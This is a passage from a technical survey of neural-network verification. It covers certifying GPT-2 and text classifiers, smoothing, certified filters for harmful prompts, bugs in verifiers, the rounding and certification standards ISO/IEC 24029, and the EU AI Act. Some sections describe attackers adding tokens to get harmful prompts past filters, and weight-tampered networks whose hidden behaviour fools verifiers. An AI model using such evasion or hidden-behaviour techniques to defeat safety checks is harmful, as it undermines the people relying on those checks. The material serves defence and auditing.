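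The best established result leaves 77 pictures unsettled on networks that are tiny compared with language models. GPT-2, from 2019, is about 1,700 times as large. Some verifiers don't handle attention. For example, it isn't among the layers that Tumlin and colleagues list for NNV3.

Computing power is partly what limits the verification of transformers. *Faith*, by Feng, Tang and colleagues, reports that verifying a transformer takes seconds, while an ordinary run takes milliseconds. Memory is another limit. For a text of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each, a matrix that relates every number in one layer to every number in the input has about 155 billion entries, or 618 gigabytes at four bytes each. Standard programs keep such matrices on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts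 two techniques from the training of large models to divide the matrices among several GPUs. This allows larger networks to be verified but does not tighten the bounds.

### Next-token results for GPT-2

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to choose the next one. Robustness can mean that the highest-scoring token stays the same when the input embeddings change slightly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests this property on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

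The method approximates the model by a linear function around the input and represents the possible outputs as a zonotope, allowing for approximation error. Finding the linear function for all 50,257 scores would take too much computation, so the method builds the zonotope for a smaller set. At a radius of 0.002, it certified the next token for 20 of 50 texts.

The allowance for error in these certificates comes partly from experiments, so they are not strict proofs. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the texts, but some certificates were false. A factor of 2 removed all the known failures across 150 tests of GPT-2 and 300 tests of BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters. However, the GPT-2 tests used only 50 different texts, and finding no failures in 50 texts is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

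The certified change is also very small. The ball would contain a different word only if that word's embedding were within 0.002 of the original in every coordinate. The certificate covers only one token of the answer. If each token had an independent 40% chance of being certified, a ten-token answer would be fully certified about once in 10,000 attempts.

Other groups are working on the same problem. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes on language models. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT*, which works towards a way of representing sets of values that suits large GPT models.

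Some alternatives to attention are much easier to bound over long texts. Recurrent models read one token at a time and update a stored state. If each number in the state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, an interval around it shrinks at every step and stays exact. If the update instead rotates pairs of numbers by the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), the true uncertainty stays the same size, but the intervals become 1.4 times as wide at each step and 218 times as wide after 16 steps.

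*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured this effect by perturbing the embedding of one token up to 1,024 tokens before the output. The interval method failed on two older recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM, but not on two models whose updates multiply each number separately by a nonnegative factor, one of them a version of Mamba. Changing the architecture can therefore matter more than improving the relaxation, as it did for certified training at large radii.

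### Edits to words and boxes around embeddings

A person typing a message can change characters and words but cannot shift an embedding by 0.002, so a more natural definition of a perturbation is a list of permitted edits, such as replacing words with synonyms. The set of possible versions is finite, and a program can try them all when the list is short, but the number grows too quickly for this to work with longer lists. Replacing 20 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 10⁹⁰ sequences, and even five choices for each of 20 words give about 95 trillion.

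A verifier can cover every combination of synonyms in a single proof by enclosing each word and its synonyms in a box in embedding space. Suppose "cold", "frigid" and "frosty" have the embeddings (0.2, 0.7), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9). The smallest box that contains them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. The boxes also contain embeddings that belong to no word, so the proof can fail even if every real combination is safe. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) also starts from a continuous set of inputs, which it represents as a zonotope and passes through the network.

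The safeNLP benchmark uses boxes around the embeddings of whole sentences. One of its two classifiers is meant to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions to a chatbot. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, produces the embeddings, which the benchmark represents with 30 numbers each. The verifier analyses a classifier with only about 4,000 parameters.

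The benchmark uses variants of each sentence that keep its meaning. Some have altered characters or words, and others are rephrasings by the language model Vicuna. For each sentence, the benchmark takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of its variants. The property to verify is that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 boxes. They proved 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662, or 61%. But a counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. If two variants of a sentence were at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also contain (0, 1), which is far from both. In 30 dimensions a box has more than a billion corners, nearly all of them far from any variant. The 61% is therefore no measure of how often a person could fool these classifiers.

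The 418 proofs have the opposite weakness, because a new rewording can fall outside the box. Suppose 50 variants define a box and someone generates one more in the same way. For each of the 30 numbers, the new variant has a 2 in 51 chance of falling outside the existing range. If the numbers are independent, the chance it lies inside the box is (49/51)³⁰, or about 30%. With 500 variants this rises to 89%, but the larger box is harder to certify. A person may also phrase the question in a way the generator never would produce.

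Anyone who relies on such a certificate should therefore report what share of new, human-written rewordings falls inside the certified boxes. The proof also starts at the embedding, so it does not bound how far a typing error can move Sentence-BERT's output.

### Smoothing by masking or deleting tokens

Randomized smoothing can certify a model against word edits without using boxes. The program makes many copies of the text, hides random words in each instead of adding Gaussian noise, and takes the classifier's most common label across the copies. An edit can affect only the copies in which an altered word is visible.

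If a text has 20 words and each copy shows four of them, a word replaced by an attacker is visible in 20% of the copies, so the vote share of the winning class can fall by at most 20 percentage points. Two replaced words can lower it by up to 36.8 points and three by up to 50.9. A class with 90% of the votes therefore keeps its majority after any two replacements, but even a unanimous vote cannot certify three. In a text of 100 words with ten visible, the maximum is six replacements. The classifier has to work on mostly hidden texts, which limits the method to tasks where a few words are enough.

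Inserting a word shifts the position of every later word, so the program instead deletes each token with probability q. If an attacker inserts r tokens, all of them are deleted in a share qʳ of the copies, which are then ordinary random copies of the original text.

The direction of the edit matters because, as Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, a deployed system sees only the text after the attack. To guard against inserted tokens, its certificate must show that removing tokens from the received text would not change the answer. The table gives the vote share needed in each direction when q is 0.9.

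| Tokens inserted, at most | Share needed on the original text, so that the label survives | Share needed on the received text, so that the label matches the original's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 84.7% | 70.5% |
| 10 | Impossible | 82.6% |
| 20 | Impossible | 93.9% |

An attacker who inserts ten tokens may change the vote but can't get a wrong label past the 82.6% threshold, so the system can decline to answer instead of giving a wrong label. These figures are true vote shares, so the program still needs many runs to get a confidence limit, which takes a lot of computation if every run uses a language model.

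### Certified input filters

Ladner and colleagues suggest using small verified models to filter the inputs to a larger language model. A filter only has to label a prompt as harmful or harmless, so it is a classifier and can be certified even if the chat model behind it cannot.

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects a filter against attackers who disguise a harmful prompt by adding text to it. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, the program runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions with the last 1, 2, … 20 tokens removed. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. One of those versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter recognises the original, no ending of up to 20 tokens can get it through. This guarantee is deterministic and holds for any deterministic filter.

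The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens:

| Permitted attack | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens in separate places | 166,751 |

The extra checks also raise the number of false alarms. For example, the harmless prompt "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes harmful when shortened to "How do I build a bomb". If each version of a harmless prompt had a 1% chance of triggering the filter, checking 21 versions could raise the rejection rate to as much as 21%.

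The certificate covers only added tokens. It does not cover attacks that reword the request, translate it or spread it over several messages, or harmful prompts that the filter misses in their original form.

### What a large chat model can be certified for

Tools can certify some narrow properties of a large chat model, mostly because the proof doesn't depend on the model's internal workings. For example, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making Of Large Language Models* (2025) checks a model that chooses actions in a task with known rules, such as moving through a grid. Its tool describes each situation in a prompt, records the model's choice and follows it to every situation that could come next. A standard model checker, Storm, then calculates whether the resulting system meets a safety requirement, such as a limit on the probability of reaching a dangerous state. The result holds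 only for those exact prompts, and only if the model always gives the same answer to each one.

Other properties can be defined precisely but not proved in practice, for example that no prompt can make the model produce a particular sentence. An exchange on the forum LessWrong, *For GPT-style LLMs, is it possible to prove statements like the following?*, concludes that such proofs are possible in theory but not remotely practical. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

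| Property | Precise definition | Certificate today |
|---|---|---|
| The filter still rejects a harmful prompt it recognises after someone adds a few tokens | Yes | Yes, for the filter |
| A classifier built on the model keeps its label after a few word edits | Yes | Yes, statistical |
| The model's actions are safe in a small task with known rules | Yes | Yes, for fixed prompts |
| The next token stays the same under tiny embedding changes | Yes | Estimates for GPT-2, no proof for large chat models |
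| No prompt produces a given sentence | Yes | No |
| The answer keeps its meaning when the user rewords the question | No | No |
| The model never gives dangerous advice, or is always truthful | No | No |

The last two rows lack a definition because nobody has a formula that covers all the ways to ask the same question, or all the dangerous answers. A developer could use a second model to classify the answers as safe or dangerous, but the certificate would then guarantee only that the second model classifies them as safe.

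## Checking that the verifier is right

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that issued it. The verifier may have a bug, or it may have analysed a file that doesn't match the network in use. Its proof may also hold only for exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its results. The verifier reports "proved" in all of these cases, so a false certificate looks like a valid one.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, describe a bug in a popular verifier, which they do not name. The bug affected properties with "or" conditions, such as "class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0". One routine checked the alternatives in turn but returned only the last result. If class 1 could score that high but class 2 could not, the verifier wrongly reported that no counterexample existed. This happened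 only with one solver option switched on, which made the bug easy to miss. The developers have since fixed it.

Conversion errors can be just as hard to notice. Suppose a team scales pixel values to between −1 and 1 before they reach the network, but the exported file omits this step. A property file with pixels from 0 to 1 then describes the wrong inputs, and the verifier may correctly prove something irrelevant. The verifier may also misread the property file. To reduce this risk, version 2.0 of VNN-LIB came with ready-made readers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml, according to Ladner and colleagues.

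### How rounding can reverse a margin

Many networks run in single-precision floating point, which stores each number with 24 significant binary digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), this format can represent only even numbers. Suppose a network computes this margin:

margin = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5

The exact margin is 0.5, so the predicted class wins. In single precision, working from left to right, the computer rounds the first sum from 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves 0, and the margin becomes −0.5, so the other class wins.

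| Arithmetic | Order of the calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Any | 0.5 |
| Single precision | Left to right | −0.5 |
| Single precision | The two large numbers first | 0.5 |
| Double precision (53 binary digits) | Left to right | 0.5 |

Scores in ordinary networks are much smaller, and so are their rounding errors. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the margin is very close to zero or when large numbers cancel inside the network.

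A careful verifier rounds its lower limits down and its upper limits up, so its rounding can't produce a false proof about the network computed in exact arithmetic. But the proof may not hold for the deployed network, which does its own rounding. If the verifier subtracts the two large numbers first, it makes no rounding error and gets a margin of exactly 0.5, while the deployed network, adding in a different order, gets −0.5. The order of additions can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of pictures in a batch.

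### What attacks on verifiers have established

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point error produces false certificates in practice, by finding adversarial images for networks that a complete verifier had certified as robust. An attacker who can also change the network could fool the incomplete verifier CROWN too. A year later, Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that exploited numerical errors in the verifiers.

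Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguished two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. They proved that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness for interval bounds, zonotopes and methods like CROWN. Interval bounds are guaranteed to cover the deployed result if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the deployed program. That guarantee is lost if the order is unknown or varies.

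Szász and colleagues also built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, with the same weights. Another, running on a GPU, rose from 0.11% to 98.11% accuracy when the batch size increased from one image to ten. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on four such networks, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of them. One of those two never showed the behaviour in the eight environments they tried, so its failure is possible but unobserved.

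These attacks require control over the weights, so they are weak evidence of how often rounding causes false certificates in ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues. That certifier is formally verified, meaning its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and it calculates in exact fractions. But the proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

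For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates caused by rounding only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search around every certified test picture found none. After Murray altered the weights, the search refuted 24 certificates for digits, 204 for pictures of clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of that dataset's certificates). The alteration lowered the digit network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Rounding is therefore a small risk for someone who trained the network, but a serious one for someone who received it from a supplier they don't trust.

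### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues counted the incorrect results and missing counterexamples in the regular track of the 2026 competition:

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five tools had none. The counts include both false proofs and violations reported without a valid counterexample, but only a false proof makes an unsafe network look safe. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. The results fit this explanation, since Agate got credit for 254 proofs but no counterexamples.

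A low count of wrong answers is weak evidence that a tool's proofs are right. When tools disagree, "proved" counts as correct unless a tool that reports a violation produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox has only two wrong answers counted against it, although its "proved" answers come from sampling, which can miss violations.

False proofs are hardest to detect on the problems where people most need a verifier. Most tools start a proof only after their own attack has failed, so a bug in the proof code tends to affect problems on which other tools' attacks fail too. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues, who developed SoundnessBench, report that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

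Agreement between verifiers doesn't prove that their answer is right, because verifiers often share code. For example, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, so a bug in it could make both return the same wrong answer.

### Problems with known answers

A more direct test is to give the verifier problems whose answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench does this with networks that contain planted counterexamples. To plant one, Zhou and colleagues choose a random point in the ball around an input and train the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, while also training it to withstand attacks everywhere else. A larger margin would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

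A verifier that reports "proved" on a problem with a planted counterexample has a bug. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also include ordinary problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume the answer is always "violated". But Kaulen and colleagues state that every problem in the 2025 competition's version had a counterexample. A verifier can also pass by answering "unknown" every time, so the test is informative only if the verifier can prove similar properties that are true.

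SAT ReLU, the competition benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks, can reveal both when a verifier misses a solution and when it reports one that doesn't exist. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, so the right answer to each problem is known.

Troxell and colleagues built problems where the network is provably robust. In one type, the correct class leads by:

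margin = 0.1 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5)

Here s is a value from an earlier layer. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the first ReLU is at least as large as the second, and the margin is at least 0.1 whatever s is. The answer is therefore certain, but the problem is still hard for a verifier. If s ranges from −2 to 2, interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLUs separately and gives a lower limit of 0.1 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.4.

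They ran five verifiers on 225 problems of several types:

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly reported a violation | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances, for example when the radius was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network is robust. These errors are false alarms, in which the verifier reports that a robust network is not robust. They found the "or" bug with a separate set of problems, where the radius was slightly too large for the network to be robust, so a counterexample had to exist.

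Some of the 225 answers are less certain than others. For 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues checked robustness by a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which could miss a counterexample. Another 31 answers depend on the exact radius calculated by a mixed-integer solver, and such solvers have their own tolerances.

### Comparing real runs with the computed bounds

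Testers can also find bugs using problems whose correct answer is unknown. The bounds that a verifier computes for a neuron must contain the neuron's actual value for every permitted input, so a tester can run the network on thousands of permitted inputs and look for values outside the bounds. If the verifier puts a neuron between −0.2 and 0.8 and a permitted input gives 0.93, the bounds are wrong, even if the verifier's final answer is right.

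ACT includes a check that compares the verifier's limits with the values that random inputs produce. It runs on the user's own network and can locate the layer where an error first appears. When the verifier splits a problem into cases, the check must test each case's limits using only inputs that belong to that case. The check can miss errors because random inputs rarely come close to the true limits. For example, if the true maximum is 0.93 but no sampled input gives more than 0.7, an incorrect upper limit of 0.8 would pass.

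### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, but rounding complicates this too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the original property while another disproved a relaxed version of it, and both would be right under the rules. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input can be at most 1, and a violation requires an output of at least 1.00005. No permitted input produces such an output, so the property holds. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, 1.00005 becomes a valid counterexample.

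In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks, and ignore the output the tool reported. The table applies the rule to a classifier, where a counterexample must have a margin of zero or less.

| Submitted input | Margin in the reference run | Result | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
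|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | −0.02 | Correct | Yes |
| Within the limits | 0.00005 | Correct with tolerance | No |
| Within the limits | 0.02 | Incorrect | No |
| Outside the limits by 0.00001 | −0.02 | Incorrect | No |

An output that misses the condition by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, because the tool may have computed a slightly different value from the reference program. But such an output no longer establishes that the property is false. Two tools can therefore still earn points for opposite answers to a borderline problem, although the organisers no longer treat the problem with this tolerance as the original one. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference program also rounds its results.

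### Certificates that allow for rounding

Proofs from most of the leading tools do not cover rounded arithmetic. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say that it allows for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but this may not extend to proofs it finds on a GPU.

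Murray's own certifier adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz certificate, which compares the margin with the most it could fall within the radius. The new condition is:

computed margin − largest possible fall − rounding error at the picture − rounding error elsewhere in the ball > 0

For example, suppose the computed margin is 0.40 and the largest possible fall is 0.35, which leaves 0.05. If rounding can change the margin by up to 0.01 at the original picture and 0.02 elsewhere in the ball, subtracting both errors leaves 0.02, and the certifier issues a certificate. If each error can reach 0.03, the result is −0.01 and the certifier does not issue one.

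The program finds these errors by working forward through the network. At each layer, it calculates how much the layer can amplify the error so far, then adds the largest new error that the layer's own rounding can cause. It also checks that no number can become too large for the format. The error limits hold for any order of additions, which addresses one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited. However, the machine-checked version of the proof covers only a single fixed order.

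This worst-case estimate can be far larger than the real error. Running the network in both single and double precision before deployment and measuring the difference gives a tighter allowance that is still sound.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for single-precision networks. The last two columns are for ERAN, a verifier that uses DeepPoly. ERAN's figures are for an ℓ∞ ball inside the ℓ2 ball, so its guarantee is weaker.

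| Network | Murray: exact arithmetic | Murray: worst-case rounding | Murray: measured rounding | ERAN: exact arithmetic | ERAN: with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

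Allowing for rounding lowers the score of Murray's method only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the larger drop there to the inputs, which are much larger relative to the radius, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Network size doesn't explain it, since the 62-class network has the same architecture and loses less than one point. ERAN loses far more than Murray's method on four of the five networks, even though Murray modified ERAN to count less rounding than a sound analysis would.

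Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. Preparing the CIFAR-10 network takes 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours for the same calculation in exact fractions. The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found and certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii.

So far the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and it certifies nothing in half precision, a 16-bit format. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray developed both with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq checks proofs the same way regardless of who wrote them, but checking that the Python code is correct depends on testing and human review.

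Another option is to avoid floating point in the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which use whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same answer in any order as long as none gets too large, so the verifier can reproduce the network's arithmetic exactly. The verifier then has to analyse the quantized network instead of the original.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

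A proof log lets anyone check a "proved" answer, as they already can with a counterexample. In the earlier two-neuron example, the verifier split the problem into cases, and with both neurons on the margin was 2.5 − 2x₁. A counterexample in this case would have to satisfy two conditions:

2.5 − 2x₁ ≤ 0

x₁ ≤ 1

Adding the first to twice the second gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. The log only has to record the multipliers, 1 and 2. A separate program, the checker, repeats the addition for every case and confirms that the cases cover all inputs. It doesn't have to choose the splits or find the multipliers itself, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

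The drawback is the size of the logs, since a search may involve millions of cases. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier learned but the proof doesn't need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verification time, on top of the time needed to produce the proof.

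*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving the property on a smaller network. The log then contains a proof that the smaller network has the property and a proof that this implies the original has it too. The method starts producing a proof only once a verifier has established that the property holds, which avoids work on failed attempts. Any verifier can do that first step, even one that can't produce proofs.

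Proof logs are not yet standard. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them in the competition a long-term goal. A log protects only against errors in the verifier's reasoning. If the network file is wrong, or if the proof assumes exact arithmetic, the checker will accept a proof that doesn't apply to the deployed network.

### A checklist for an auditor

1. Run a few thousand test inputs through both the deployed system and the network file, and record the largest difference between their scores. Use the deployment hardware and batch sizes.
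2. Keep the exact network and property files, along with the verifier's version, settings and hardware.
3. Test the property file on inputs with known results. The original input must not count as a counterexample, and a permitted input with the wrong label must.
4. Run every reported counterexample on the deployed system.
5. Ask for the lower limit on each margin as well as the answer. If the scores in the deployed system and the file differ by up to 0.00002, a lower limit of 0.00001 is not convincing. A larger limit is reassuring but doesn't rule out rounding errors elsewhere in the ball.
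6. Try the verifier on problems with known answers, both true and false, using the same layer types and settings as the real job. Reverse the order of any "or" conditions and check that the answers stay the same.
7. Attack a sample of the certified inputs with a different program and a longer time limit than the verifier used.
8. Repeat a sample of the proofs with a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's bounding library or solver. If the tool can produce proof logs, check them with a separate program.
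9. Find out who could have changed the weights. If the answer includes anyone untrusted, require a certificate that allows for rounding in the deployed format.
10. Write down whether each certificate assumes exact arithmetic, and report "proved" answers that come from sampling separately.

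## Using certificates as evidence under standards and regulation

Under the main standards and rules on neural-network robustness, developers are generally expected to choose a property and a threshold and to justify both. None of these documents sets a radius or certified accuracy that a model must reach. A certificate is one kind of evidence a developer can offer, and its value depends on how closely the certified property matches the developer's claim to the regulator.

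### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are producing a three-part series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is a technical report that surveys the available methods and contains no requirements. Part 2, on formal methods, is a full international standard of 23 pages, which ISO/IEC (2023) published in August 2023. ISO/IEC still listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development in June 2026, although voting on the draft had closed. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

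The procedure in part 2 has three steps:

1. Define the network in a mathematical model that captures all its possible behaviours.
2. State the requirement mathematically.
3. Use a formal method to check whether the network meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

In practice, the first two steps produce the network file and the VNN-LIB property file, and the verifier performs the third. The methods in part 2 include solvers, model checking and abstract interpretation, of which bound propagation is one form.

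The developer also has to define the domain, meaning the inputs the network is supposed to handle. For a face-recognition camera, the definition might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels that are more than 70% visible. Clearly defined attributes for the domain are a requirement ("shall" in ISO documents), while training data that represents real use is only a recommendation ("should").

Part 2 names four kinds of property. The last three examples are invented.

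| Property | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same as inputs vary | A car is still labelled "car" after a rotation of up to 5 degrees |
| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when inputs change | A 1% change in a reading moves the estimated speed by at most 2 km/h |
| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most | The pixels of a road sign matter more than the sky behind it |
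| Reachability | Whether a system that the network controls can get into certain states | A drone never enters another aircraft's safety zone |

A robustness certificate proves a stability property. The developer can ask a closed question, such as whether the label is stable within a radius of 2/255, or an open one, such as what the largest stable radius is. A developer who follows part 2 must state a stability property to prove that a network keeps performing on noisy inputs, but can choose the radius.

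ISO/IEC also warn that a local property covers only the region around one test input. Most certificates for image classifiers are local because a global property, which covers every possible input, is hard to write down unless each input variable has a meaning, such as the speed of an aircraft.

The published text of part 2 has at least two editorial slips. It defines "model checking" as the "formal expression of a theory", which was the definition of "model" in the 2022 draft. A note also describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when an input change is informative, which contradicts the definition directly above the note. Anyone who cites part 2 should therefore write out each property in full instead of relying on the defined terms.

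The introduction to part 2 describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, despite problems of scale, but for large language models this is true only in principle.

### Thresholds in the statistical draft

The draft of part 3, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in December 2025, covers thresholds in more detail. A developer must specify the robustness objectives at the start of a project, then set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in the documentation. The assessment must cover each kind of perturbation separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations. Once the system is in use, the developer must regularly collect new data and test it against the same thresholds.

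The draft contains no numerical threshold. Depending on the method, the developer sets a limit on the drop in performance, the share of failed tests or the estimated probability of a violation. The network counts as robust if the measured value is below that limit.

That rule does not account for sampling error. Suppose the limit is a 2% failure rate and the network fails one test out of 100. It passes because its measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. A stricter developer would require the upper confidence limit to be below 2%, which takes at least 149 tests, even if the network fails none of them.

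The draft's treatment of adversarial examples is weaker still. It proposes measuring how often the network misclassifies inputs under a fixed maximum perturbation, and suggests attacks including PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method. A developer could apparently follow this advice using only the single-step attack, which would give a very loose upper bound on robustness. A certificate for the same maximum perturbation would be much better evidence.

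ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft that sampling methods are not sound, though they can explore more of the input space than formal methods and can find counterexamples. Two groups of methods are based on how well the data separates into classes and on the curvature of the network's outputs. ISO/IEC recommend these only for comparing models and advise against using them alone as an absolute assessment.

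Randomized smoothing fits neither part well. It relies on sampling, so it is not among the formal methods in part 2, and the draft of part 3 does not mention it. However, its certificate covers every change within the radius, including deliberate ones. A developer who submits a smoothing certificate will probably have to explain the guarantee without relying on either part.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

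Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products.

The article names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Where appropriate, a provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use them. The article does not prescribe a method, norm, radius or pass mark. A provider can also achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system that takes over after a fault, so the network need not be certifiable.

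A certificate could still be useful in the instructions for use and the technical documentation. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. Annex IV requires the documentation to include the robustness metrics, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Certified accuracy at a stated radius would be a precise entry in both.

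The original dates for these obligations were August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delays some compliance requirements, according to Philip Haynes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (November). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave the amendment its final approval in June 2026. The Commission had proposed 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. On that timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind providers of high-risk systems at the end of 2026.

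European standards could make the article's general wording more specific. If the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal as supporting the Act, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Joint Technical Committee 21 of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) has the task of drafting such standards, including on robustness and cybersecurity. The committee also worked with ISO and IEC on part 2 of the 24029 series, but that collaboration doesn't give part 2 the same legal effect. Even a cited standard would be voluntary, although a provider who didn't follow it would have to demonstrate compliance another way.

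Article 15 mostly does not apply directly to aircraft. The Act leaves them to EU aviation law, whose future rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

### Why aviation regulators are interested in proofs

Rules for conventional aircraft software require engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, explains why this doesn't work for neural networks. He points out that a few tests can easily exercise 100% of a network's code without revealing unintended behaviour, and that no single weight or neuron corresponds to a requirement. The developer therefore needs another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

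The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning. Issue 2 covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes EASA's W-shaped development process, which adds phases for training and verifying a model to the usual sequence of design and testing. The concept paper sets objectives for this process, known as learning assurance, and leaves applicants to propose suitable methods.

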